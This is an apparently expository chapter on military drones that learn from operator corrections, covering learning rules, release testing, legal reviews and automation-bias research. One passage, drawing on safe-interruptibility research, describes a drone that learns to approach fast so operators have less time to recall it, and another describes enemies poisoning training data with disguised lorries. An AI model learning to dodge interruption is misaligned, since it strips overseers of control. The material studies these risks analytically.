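Suppose the patrol drone scores viewpoints by picture sharpness (weight 1.0) and distance from houses (weight 0.2). It proposes viewpoint A, with values of 0.9 for sharpness and 0.2 for distance, and the operator moves it to viewpoint B, with values of 0.6 and 0.8. With a step size of 0.5, the weight for sharpness falls to 0.85 and the weight for distance rises to 0.5. A's score drops from 0.94 to about 0.87 and B's rises from 0.76 to 0.91, so the drone would now choose B. But if the operator moved the drone to avoid smoke, and smoke is not among the features, the software has learned a preference about houses that the operator never expressed.

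The third rule learns from ratings. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, a person watches the system and rewards or punishes what it does. The system learns to predict these ratings and chooses the action with the best prediction. A simple update is

new prediction = old prediction + step size × (rating − old prediction)

If the drone predicts an approval of 0.6 for nominating a certain type of lorry, and the operator approves (a rating of 1), a step size of 0.1 raises the prediction by a tenth of the difference, to 0.64. After many nominations, the prediction settles near the share of them that the operator approves. This share measures the quality of the nominations only if the operator's approvals depend on that quality.

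### How people really intervene

Testing such methods on people is slow, so researchers often develop them with simulated supervisors. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked whether these simulated supervisors were realistic. Eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three handling tasks, over 24 runs with about 200,000 recorded steps.

Many simulated supervisors step in when the robot's current action is poor. The real ones did not behave like this. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not people took over at that moment. What distinguished the takeovers was that the robot had stopped making progress over the preceding steps. The researchers therefore built a simulated supervisor that is more likely to intervene when

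V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ

where V estimates how close the robot is to succeeding, k is how far back the supervisor looks and δ is the least progress that he or she will tolerate. This supervisor ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with real people did, and the alternatives matched that order less well. Six methods make a short list, and the researchers had fitted k and δ to human data, so the formula needs testing on other tasks.

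People's corrections were also worse than their demonstrations of the whole task, and often differed from what the robot eventually learned to do. Some of these differences were probably harmless, since a robot can grasp an object from the left or the right. But a system that copied every correction could mix incompatible methods. *ROVE* (2026) also treats takeovers of a humanoid robot as data of mixed quality, and cites research in which a poorly matched takeover made the robot's hand jump and worsened its later performance. *OHP-RL* uses interventions as reference signals rather than actions to copy.

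Imperfect corrections can still be useful. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, describes clothes-folding experiments in which more expert examples helped less and less, while corrections made where the robot failed kept improving it.

These robots can try again, and someone can easily check whether a shirt is folded. A weapon has no comparable measure of success, because its sensors cannot confirm that a target was lawful. People helped the robots that looked stuck, but a drone's attack on the wrong lorry may be progressing smoothly, so its operator would not see that signal. Designers would have to find out when weapon operators intervene before choosing a rule for learning from those interventions.

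### One abort, several lessons

Suppose the operator aborts the patrol drone's attack on a lorry. The command is clear, but the lesson depends on the reason:

| Reason for the abort | Appropriate lesson |
|---|---|
| The lorry belongs to a farm | Correct the target-recognition model |
| The lorry is military, but there are people beside it | Leave the recognition model alone and improve the detection of bystanders |
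| The commander needs the drone elsewhere | Learn nothing about this lorry |
| The operator pressed the wrong button | Discard the example |

If the software labels the target of every abort "not a military lorry", most of its new labels may be wrong. Out of 100 aborts, operators might make 40 because the target was the wrong object, 50 because bystanders were nearby and 10 because priorities had changed. The software would store 60 incorrect labels. It would nominate fewer lorries of that type, including real military ones, and would be no better at noticing people next to any other vehicle. In their longer paper, Sperrle and colleagues draw on research showing that one action can express several intentions, and warn that users also misclick or give wrong information without realising it.

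The obvious remedy is to record why the operator aborted. The console could offer a few reasons, including "other" and "not sure", and send each answer to the part of the software it concerns. The menu must appear only after the command has taken effect, because a five-second delay to a recall would use up the whole margin in the earlier 40-second example. Busy operators may press whichever reason comes first, so a second person should be able to check the answer against the picture and the final seconds of video. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) similarly calls for military systems to keep a record that links inputs to the resulting actions or recommendations, for use in investigations and retraining.

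The timing of an abort can be as misleading as the reason for it. If operators abort after several seconds of growing doubt, the drone's last action before the abort may not be its mistake. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem for robot movements. The operator sees the planned motion projected into the workspace and can take over before the robot carries it out. The software then pairs the rejected plan with what the operator did instead, starting from the same position and covering the same length of time. The pair shows much more precisely what the operator objected to, but not why. On the patrol drone, a preview of the attack path would also allow the correction to come safely before the last abort point.

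### Approvals that hide mistakes

An approval looks less ambiguous than an abort, but it can be a worse teacher. Suppose the patrol drone makes 1,000 nominations, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong. The operator approves all 800 correct ones and, through haste or trust in the machine, also approves 180 of the wrong ones:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 0 | 800 |
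| Wrong | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

Of the software's 1,000 nominations, 80% were correct, but the operator approved 980 of them, so its accuracy appears to be 98% in the records. Nearly one in five of the approved targets (180 of 980) was wrong.

Training on these answers makes the problem worse, because for every wrong nomination labelled as wrong, the software receives nine wrong ones labelled as right. A TAMER-style predictor would learn to predict an approval of about 0.9 for such cases and continue nominating them. More data of the same kind would not help, because 10,000 nominations would give the same 98% and make it look more reliable. Commanders may also take the high figure as a sign that less supervision is necessary.

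Feldman and colleagues describe how an operator can gradually end up in this position when a system ranks its recommendations and nearly always puts the right one first.

The software has no other source of truth, so someone other than the operator has to supply independent labels. A reviewer could check a random 100 of the 1,000 nominations without knowing what the operator answered. About 80 would be right, give or take eight, which is enough to rule out an accuracy of 98%. The reviewer would also find that the operator had refused only about two of the roughly 20 wrong nominations, so the review measures the operator as well as the software.

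The reviewer needs to be someone other than the operator and to have better evidence. If the drone's picture is too blurred to show farm workers, a second person looking at the same picture will probably make the same mistake. Later images or reports from people on the ground would be more independent, but such evidence may no longer exist if the drone has destroyed the vehicle. An army would therefore learn most safely from exercises and from patrols on which an unarmed drone nominates targets.

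### Cases that nobody reviews

The operator doesn't see vehicles that the drone never nominates, just as the operator doesn't see moral issues that its software fails to refer. If 5,000 vehicles pass and the drone nominates 1,000, the operator gives no answers about the other 4,000 for the software to learn from.

Learning can create such gaps. Suppose operators refuse several military lorries because of bystanders, and the software wrongly learns to classify the lorries as non-military. It stops nominating them, which removes the evidence that could have revealed the error. The topic-sorting agents have the same problem because an agent that has stopped making suggestions in some situation receives no new responses there. Sperrle and colleagues let users request a suggestion by hand, which also signals to the agent that its help might be relevant. A drone operator could similarly mark a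 vehicle the software had passed over, but only after noticing it. Checking a random sample of the vehicles that the drone did not nominate would also find errors that nobody had suspected.

Another remedy is for the system to ask for help when it is uncertain. ThriftyDAgger, another descendant of DAgger, does so when a situation is unlike those it has trained on or when the estimated risk of failure is high, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026) and the *Data Pyramid* survey. This directs the operator's limited time to cases where an answer is likely to teach the system something, but it does not find mistakes that the software makes confidently. If the patrol drone asked for a careful second look at its 100 least certain nominations, that review might catch 60 of the 200 wrong ones. The other 140 would pass as before, perhaps with less scrutiny, because the operator had come to rely on being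 asked. A learning weapon would therefore need both questions about uncertain cases and random checks of apparently certain ones.

An operator's silence is also hard to interpret. If a weapon attacks unless someone vetoes it, its designers may be tempted to record every attack without a veto as approved. But the operator may have been busy with another drone, or the link may have failed. Sperrle's topic software counts silence as half a rejection, whereas this weapon would count it as full approval. In both cases the designer, not the user, decides what silence means. MILE, a method that *Training in Deployment* (2026) summarises, learns from silence more carefully by modelling how people decide to intervene and using that model to interpret the times when they do not. For a weapon, the model would have to include whether the operator had seen the picture and had time to act. Where the records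 do not show this, the safest label is "unknown".

### When stopping a system distorts what it learns

Some systems learn by reinforcement. They try actions, receive a numerical reward and come to prefer the actions that earn more. Interrupting such a system changes its rewards, which can change its behaviour in unintended ways. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important and earns a higher reward. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in.

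Suppose a robot earns 10 points for fetching a box from outside and 6 for sorting indoors. If its owner interrupts half of the trips outside because of rain, and an interrupted trip earns nothing, fetching earns an average of 5 points. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner still wants the boxes and only meant to protect it from the rain.

On a weapon, the same effect could undermine control. Suppose a drone earns one point for every completed attack. When it approaches slowly, operators recall it half the time, so it averages 0.5 points. A fast approach leaves them less time to react, so they recall it only 20% of the time and its average rises to 0.8. The drone learns to approach fast because that scores better, even if it has no concept of an operator or any aim of avoiding one.

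Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it learns the behaviour that would be best without them. Whether it does can depend on a detail of its update rule. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action from its reward plus the value of the best action available next. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the value of the action actually taken next. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, being recalled by the operator is worth 0, and the system multiplies future values by 0.9. After a recall, Q-learning still credits the previous step with 9 points of future value, while Sarsa credits it with 0. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible as well.

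The proofs of safe interruptibility rely on idealised conditions, such as enough exploration for the system to try every action in every situation repeatedly, which no weapon could do outside a simulator. Safe interruptibility also does not correct a faulty reward. A safely interruptible drone that is rewarded for attacking farm lorries will keep trying to attack them, however often its operator recalls it.

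Safe interruptibility requires a system to learn as if nobody had stopped it, which conflicts with learning from corrections, where the stop is valuable information. A method called RLIF learns from the stop by treating an intervention as a sign that the robot was doing badly. In a weapon, penalizing interventions this way would strengthen the incentive to avoid being stopped, unless the software could attach the penalty to the error that prompted the recall and not to the recall itself.

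Rewarding corrections can fail in the opposite way, by teaching a robot to repeat the mistakes that made a person take over. Suppose the robot receives a bonus of 1 for each step in which a person guides it. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes part of this bonus back to earlier steps, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the mistake just before the takeover earns 0.9. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by keeping two estimates. The first learns only from success at the task and supplies all predictions about the future. The second adds the bonus to the guided step itself and is used to choose the robot's actions. The bonus therefore encourages the robot to try what the person did, but never reaches the steps before the takeover. They report success rates 10–50% higher than those of competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

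Separating an operator's commands from the software's training would suit weapons too. A recall would stop the drone at once but have no automatic effect on its training. A reviewer would later establish why the operator recalled the drone and decide what, if anything, the software should learn from it. This is slower than learning from every button press, but operators could recall a drone without wondering what they were teaching it. The decision about when to put a reviewed lesson into service is separate.

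### Whose judgement the system learns

The topic-sorting agents predicted computer scientists' choices better than linguists' choices because a computer scientist had trained them. A weapon that learns from its operators would acquire the habits of particular people, and the next operator might not share them. One crew may reject any lorry with a canvas cover as a target, while another approves most of them. Software trained on both crews' decisions would apply a compromise that neither crew chose.

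Feldman and colleagues propose that known individuals, whom they call "mentors", train the system for a particular deployment. Operators would know who the mentors were and could trace a recommendation back to the person whose examples produced it. This would help operators judge how far to trust a recommendation and help investigators find the source of any faulty behaviour the system had learned, although the mentor could still be wrong. The proposal is only a sketch. Feldman and colleagues also expect learning weapons to reduce people's role in combat, and suggest that regulation and prohibition might be the better answer.

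El-Assady suggests using the system's model of its operator as a safeguard. If someone else suddenly took over the controls, their inputs would not fit the model, and the system could stop. This might prevent misuse of a captured console, but it could also halt the drone at every shift change unless the new operator could identify themselves. An ordinary login would provide some of the same protection without a learned profile of the operator's behaviour.

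The source of a correction matters even more when it may not be a person. *UniIntervene++* describes software that decides when to take over from a learning robot, which correction to make and when to hand back control, while a human takes over only as a backstop. Such a tool can spare people many hours of supervision. But if its corrections entered a weapon's training data under the same label as an operator's, the record would overstate how much human judgement the system had received. *Training in Deployment* already sorts its robot's data by where each action came from. A weapon's records would need to show whether each correction or label came from the operator who watched the attack, a reviewer who labelled it later, or a program that answered in place of either.

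## When learned changes are allowed to take effect

A reviewed correction does not affect the patrol drone until someone adds it to the drone's mission software. If an operator rejects a farm lorry that the drone nominated as a target on Monday morning, the drone could stop nominating such lorries within the hour, on Tuesday's patrol, or after the next tested release in three months. An early change keeps the drone from repeating the mistake, but the drone may then behave differently from the one the operator trained on.

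### During a mission, between missions or in a tested release

With in-mission learning, the drone adjusts its own model as it flies. Suppose it nominates any vehicle that scores at least 0.70 for resemblance to a military lorry. Farm lorries score 0.80, and each time the operator refuses one, their score falls by 0.04. After three refusals the score is 0.68 and the drone stops nominating them. This quickly spares the operator more false nominations, but military lorries of the same make may now also score too low to be nominated. An operator who takes over at noon sees no nominations and has no way of knowing why, because the morning briefing described a drone that still nominated these lorries.

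When the model is updated between missions, technicians collect the day's answers, retrain the model overnight and load it before the next flight. The operator waits a day for the correction, but the drone uses the same model throughout each flight, and someone can tell the crew about the change before take-off.

In a tested release, the answers go into a candidate version that evaluators examine before anyone flies with it. The operator may have to work around a known mistake for months, but what they learn about how the drone behaves stays true until the next release.

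| Arrangement | What the operator gains | What the operator loses | Effect on other operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-mission learning | Corrections work within minutes | The drone may behave differently by the end of a patrol | Reaches anyone who takes over the same drone, and other crews at once if drones share lessons |
| Update between missions | Corrections work by the next flight | Yesterday's experience may mislead | Reaches the drone's next operator and every crew that gets the same update |
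| Tested release | Stable behaviour and known test results | Known mistakes persist for weeks or months | Reaches everyone who receives the release |

Keeping lessons within one drone stops a bad lesson from spreading to the others, but ten drones that learn separately soon behave differently. An operator who switches drones then has to learn how the new one behaves. Feldman and colleagues suggest that what a system learns from its mentors during a deployment could later be added to the shared models. Every crew would then benefit from one crew's experience but also inherit its mistakes, so the merged model would need the same testing as any other release.

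### How the US military retrains its software

The best-documented military examples involve retraining between versions. The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. According to Allen (2017), people labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and analysts tried early versions and told the developers what was wrong with them. By December, analysts were using the software on real drone missions against Islamic State.

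Maven's developers also built a button marked "train AI" into the analysts' screens. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, described how it worked in C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018):

1. An analyst sees the software mistake a palm tree for a person and presses the button.
2. The system captures the video frames before and after that moment.
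3. The frames leave the theatre of operations, and people relabel them.
4. The developer retrains the model and sends it back to the field.

Floyd said the whole cycle could take about a day or less. In Africa, where Maven deployed its first algorithm, staff retrained it six times in five days. At that rate, an analyst could have returned from three days off to software three or four versions newer. Floyd did not mention a separate test between retraining and redeployment, though there may have been one. A hasty update mattered less than it would on a weapon, because the software only pointed things out to analysts.

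Operators could also choose which algorithm to use and set the confidence threshold for its alerts. One operator might set the threshold at 80%, while another might lower it to 20% to catch things a person would miss. Changing these settings gives operators some of the responsiveness of in-mission learning without changing the model. They know what has changed and can change it back.

The Maven Smart System, a later product of the project, helps soldiers find and choose targets and sends strike requests up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined the system in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and production. The cycles coincided with exercises that could end in live fire at practice targets. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the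 developers to improve it. This is close to the tested-release arrangement, but Probasco studied how the Army organised the work and did not measure whether each version was more accurate than the last.

The US Navy uses software to find sea mines in sonar images. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Navy could send new models to its underwater drones when they surfaced, which had cut the time for an update from six months to less than a week. A drone could therefore surface partway through a deployment and dive again with a different model, even though it had learned nothing itself.

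Domino Data Lab, the company behind the Navy's retraining platform, won a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026 to expand the work. Its chief operating officer claimed in Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026) that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week rather than a year. This vendor's estimate covers the speed of retraining, not how many mines the hastily retrained model would miss.

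### Ukraine's shared battlefield data

In March 2026, Ukraine's then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukrainian companies and foreign partners could train models on the country's combat footage under a new government resolution, according to Euromaidan Press' *AI data for autonomous drone development* (2026). The data include millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Partners train their models on a platform that does not give them direct access to sensitive material.

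Ukraine was already using such data to train software that detects ground and air targets in Delta, its battle-management system. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that the data comes from more than 9,000 drones in the air, as well as acoustic and electronic-warfare sensors. But developers interviewed for the article complained that the data's quality was inconsistent. One of them, who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard, considered good labels far more important than the quality of the model.

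In August 2026 the United Kingdom signed an agreement for access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs database. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who confirmed that Britain might use the data in software for decision support and target identification. If it does, labels made in Ukraine could change what a British operator sees. The operator would probably never meet the people who labelled the footage, and might be looking at vehicles and a landscape that differ from those in it.

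None of this amounts to a weapon that learns in combat. The reported Ukrainian "Terminator" drones and the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia may have selected targets on their own, but a fixed model can do that. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a commentary warning about adaptive weapons, acknowledges that neither case shows military AI adapting to battlefield data.

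A claim that a drone learned in combat would need primary evidence that its model changed after launch, such as design documents, logs or recovered software. An observer who sees a drone behave differently from one day to the next cannot tell whether it learned during a mission or received an update afterward. Learning during a mission is also of little use to a drone that destroys itself in its attack, unless it can first transmit what it has learned. It would make more sense for reusable drones, such as the hypothetical patrol drone.

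### Why a test does not certify a changing system

Suppose evaluators show the patrol drone's software 300 civilian vehicles and it nominates none of them. They can be about 95% confident that it wrongly nominates fewer than 1% of such vehicles. This conclusion holds only for vehicles like those in the test and for the version they tested, so it no longer applies if the model changes on the first patrol.

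The evaluators cannot test every version that learning might produce because there are too many. Twenty yes-or-no answers from an operator can form 1,048,576 different sequences, and each might leave the drone with a slightly different model. Testing the learning process on a sample of sequences would reveal common faults, but the sample might not resemble what operators and enemies actually do. Puscas adds that a system learns differently in training and in operation, and that even its developers may struggle to understand how its internal model has changed.

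Some guarantees can still hold after a system learns if they do not depend on the learned part. For example, separate, fixed software could block the drone's weapon until the operator approves its use. Engineers might then prove that no output of the recognition model can bypass this block. The proof would hold after any number of updates to the model, but it would not show that the drone nominates the right vehicles. A testing guidebook from the US Department of Defense (2025) recommends such formal methods as a complement to physical tests. It also calls for ongoing evaluation as developers refine a model.

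Freezing the model does not solve the problem either, because the surroundings change. The Marine Corps major who led the mine-detection project told Bloomberg that models often need rapid retraining for new terrain, such as a rocky seabed instead of a sandy one. A version that performed well in spring may perform much worse by autumn, even if its software is unchanged. There is therefore a strong case for updating models frequently, but each update must be tested separately.

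### How an enemy can shape what the software learns

An enemy can deceive a fixed model by disguising a target. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario from a symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that sensors no longer recognise them. The other side updates its software in response.

The update can create a new weakness. Suppose technicians add 200 pictures of tyre-covered tanks to the training data, but none of civilian vehicles carrying tyres. The model may learn that tyres indicate a tank. It would then nominate lorries taking tyres to a scrapyard, even though every new label was correct. Adding pictures of civilian lorries carrying tyres would reduce this risk, but someone has to think of doing so before the update takes effect.

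In data poisoning, the enemy deliberately influences the training examples. Allen warned in 2017 that hackers might do this through a cyberattack on the data set, but an enemy may not need to hack anything. It could send military lorries loaded with hay past the patrol drone every day. Operators would take them for farm vehicles and reject them as targets, and the software would learn to ignore that type of lorry. The enemy could then use the same lorries to carry ammunition.

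This attack would work fastest against in-mission learning. The enemy could watch the drone, see when it stopped reacting and adjust the trick within hours. With a tested release, the enemy has to wait months without knowing whether the false examples were accepted. Reviewers also have time to ask why there were 50 refusals of the same lorry on one road.

Feldman and colleagues warn that the more adaptable a classifier is, the easier it is to manipulate. They draw on research into detecting cyberattacks, which gives reason for caution but doesn't measure how easily a weapon could be misled. If armies pool their data, one set of false examples could reach the software of several of them. Feldman and colleagues recommend using several different models for the same task, so that a single weakness does not disable them all. But models trained on the same false examples may still make the same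 mistake.

### Releasing a new version safely

A cautious release process for the patrol drone might work like this:

1. **Freeze the version in service.** Every drone flies with a numbered version that cannot change in flight. The system records operators' answers but does not learn from them yet.
2. **Limit what may change.** Retraining may adjust how the software recognises permitted types of target. It may not add new types, extend the patrol area or alter the approval and recall commands.
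3. **Train a candidate version.** Developers use only reviewed examples and record where each one came from. If some turn out to be false, they can remove them and retrain.
4. **Compare it with the current version.** Evaluators run both on the same fixed test set, and on recent pictures that neither has seen.
5. **Approve or reject the release.** A named person outside the development team decides, and signs for the decision.
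6. **Tell the operators.** Before their next flight, they receive a short account of what has improved, what has got worse and what nobody has tested.
7. **Keep the old version ready.** If the new one performs badly, technicians can restore the previous version quickly.

The comparison has to look at different kinds of vehicle separately. Suppose the evaluators test both versions on 1,000 civilian vehicles:

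| Civilian vehicles in the test | Wrongly nominated by current version | Wrongly nominated by candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 farm lorries | 60 | 18 |
| 300 cars | 9 | 6 |
| 100 buses | 2 | 12 |
| Total: 1,000 | 71 | 36 |

The candidate makes about half as many mistakes overall but wrongly nominates six times as many buses. A rule based only on the total would approve it. A better rule would reject any candidate whose wrong nominations of a particular type of vehicle exceed a set limit, especially a type that may carry dozens of people.

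A fixed test set lets evaluators compare versions of a model, but it becomes outdated. A set assembled before the enemy began covering tanks with tyres contains no pictures of such tanks. Developers may also tune the model to the test if they see the pictures too often. Evaluators therefore need to keep some pictures secret and add new ones without discarding the old.

Rolling back to an earlier version cannot undo an attack, and it restores that version's mistakes along with its strengths. Operators need to be told about a rollback just as they do about an update, because otherwise they will watch for the wrong errors. If false training examples caused the problem and are not removed, the problem will return when the model is next retrained.

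US policy contains parts of such a process. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers their design, testing and fielding. Scharre (2023) points out that the revised text adds a requirement for data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, reads the directive as requiring new testing after changes to a system's operating state, including changes caused by machine learning. That requirement would be hard to meet for a weapon that kept learning in flight.

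The seven steps may take too long if the enemy changes its disguise every few days. In the meantime, a commander who learns about the tyres can order crews to inspect every tyre-covered vehicle themselves, or lower the score at which the drone alerts them. These simpler measures create more work, but the crews understand them and can cancel them at once.

### When a changed weapon needs another legal review

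Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that this is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in both peacetime and war. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

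The article does not define how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. This mattered less when a missile stayed much the same throughout its service. According to Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it*, lawyers could assume that the weapon they had assessed was the one used in war, and a significant modification would call for a new assessment. That assumption fails when software changes every week, and it remains unclear which of those changes are significant.

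Official guidance often takes a broad view of which changes to a weapon call for legal review. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews includes existing weapons whose function a state has altered and weapons that a state has modified after an earlier review. A 2011 US Air Force instruction likewise covered weapons that the service had modified. Taken literally, such wording could require a review of every update, which would be slow and might discourage an army from correcting a model it knows to be faulty.

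Under a narrower test, a new review is needed only if the weapon's function has changed. Retraining the patrol drone to recognise farm lorries better would not need a new review, but adding buses as a type of target would. Letting the drone attack without approval would change its function even more. This test is easy to apply, but it would not require a review of the candidate version in the table, which endangers far more bus passengers even though its function is the same as before.

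The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* supports a stricter test. A reviewer must be able to foresee a weapon's effects in the normal or expected circumstances of its use. If learning makes the earlier forecast unreliable, the legal conclusion loses its basis, even if the weapon still does the same job.

Many legal scholars favour repeated reviews in the field. These suit updates made between missions, because a lawyer can examine a new version before anyone uses it. If a weapon learns during a mission, however, the review may come only after the changed weapon has attacked. Whether such a late review is lawful depends on how much legal risk the learning creates. Occasional checks might be enough for a drone that learns to save fuel, but one that learns whom to attack would need a review before each change takes effect.

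States could instead review the permitted range of learning in advance. *Recital 128* of the EU AI Act, which excludes military systems, describes a similar approach for civilian ones. Under the recital, a change that may affect a high-risk system's compliance generally makes it a new system that needs a new assessment. Changes from continued learning are exempt if the developer determined them beforehand and the original assessment covered them. This approach works only if someone can predict the range of possible changes, which may be feasible for a camera setting but is much harder for a model that recognises targets in a war.

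Software that supports targeting may not count as a weapon. Belgium's review order, reproduced by SIPRI (2017), covers weapon systems designed to put people or materiel out of action. The patrol drone clearly fits this description. The Maven Smart System fits it less easily, because it supplies information and people give the order to fire. A change to its model could still alter which targets they consider, however, and a state could review the system as a "means or method of warfare" instead.

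Outsiders can rarely find out how states answer these questions. Article 36 (2016), a campaign organisation named after the provision, notes that states don't have to publish their reviews and that no international body checks them. New evidence about a learning weapon could emerge every day, and Article 36 also reports that the ICRC has advised states to revisit a review if new evidence emerges after deployment.

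The most practical answer is to write measurable limits into the original review. If the lawyers approved the patrol drone because it wrongly nominated only 2% of buses as targets, their opinion should state that figure and the highest rate they would accept. Any release above the limit would then need a new review, whatever its developers called the change. Each release must be compared with the version the lawyers reviewed, because ten releases that each added one percentage point would raise the error rate from 2% to 12%, even though each would look like a minor change from the one before.

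## How operators change as they work with the machine

A legal review can limit how often the patrol drone's software makes mistakes, but the number of wrong attacks also depends on how many of those mistakes the operator catches. Suppose the software wrongly nominates 2% of buses as targets and the operator refuses nine out of ten of these nominations. The drone then attacks one bus in 500. If, after six months of mostly correct nominations, the operator refuses only half of the wrong ones, the drone attacks one bus in 100. The danger to passengers is five times as high, although the software has not changed and would pass the same tests.

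### Watching for rare errors

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened twelve times in each half hour. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in the later ones. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth prevented it by alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

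People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Two years later, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that most such misses disappeared if people could correct their last answer, which suggests that they had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "no". Later experiments with harder pictures still found many misses, but giving the patrol drone's operator a few seconds to withdraw an approval would catch some errors and have little downside.

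A third cause is a machine that seems dependable. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) gave people a simple flight simulation in which software monitored the engines while they steered and managed the fuel. Participants noticed about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four in five when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to monitor the engines noticed nearly all the failures, so the problem arose when other work competed for their attention. A drone operator who also answers the radio and writes reports is therefore at greater risk of missing failures than one who only monitors the machine.

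### Why better automation can weaken supervision

Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in a 1983 article, "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor a machine that makes decisions faster than anyone can check them, and take over when something unusual happens. Unusual situations require the most skill, but the operator has had the least practice in handling them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

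She argued from experience in industrial plants and did not run an experiment, but later studies support her point about skills. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls mostly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. If weapon operators lose skills in the same order, testing only whether they can work the controls will miss the decline in these mental skills, which matters most.

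In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

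As designers add automation and make it more reliable, the people who oversee it become less aware of critical information and less able to take over. Mica Endsley calls this the "automation conundrum". In a 1995 experiment, she and Esin Kiris gave people an automated adviser for driving decisions and then let it fail. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide for themselves. They had perceived the information as well as the others but understood less of what it meant.

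The "lumberjack effect" combines this drawback with a benefit. With more automation, people perform better while it works but worse when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. The main evidence is the 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised in the dispute over levels of automation. It ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated and correlated the rank with each outcome, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average correlation was 0.51 for performance while the automation worked, −0.34 for performance after it failed and −0.29 for situation awareness. The first result is solid. The other two were statistically significant on a one-sided test but would not have been on the usual two-sided test.

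The harm was most likely when a system recommended or chose actions rather than only analysing information. On the patrol drone, this is roughly the difference between proposing one vehicle as a target and outlining every vehicle in the picture.

Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the effect on expert crews in a full-scale nuclear-plant simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). The crews used software that automated operating procedures to different degrees. Crews with more automation handled a failure no worse than those with less, and scored better on the experiment's measure of situation awareness.

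In their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means "degree of automation"), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues object that the failure should have been in the software helping the crews, which kept working, rather than in a plant valve, which stuck. They also point out that each condition had only eight crews, and that operators reported more of the expected problems as automation increased.

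The objection about the valve is a good one. The equivalent failure on the patrol drone would be a jammed camera mount, with target recognition working normally. A weapon's supervisor has to worry more about errors in the recognition software, a kind of failure the experiment did not test. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect remains unproven in complex workplaces. Research on driving has not settled the question either, since Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings about drivers as mixed.

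### Experiments on deferring to a machine

Automation bias can lead an operator to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to follow the machine's advice against other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulation, where a set of dials was always correct. Students with only the dials responded correctly to 97% of events, while students who also had a computerised aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events that it failed to report. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the dials contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

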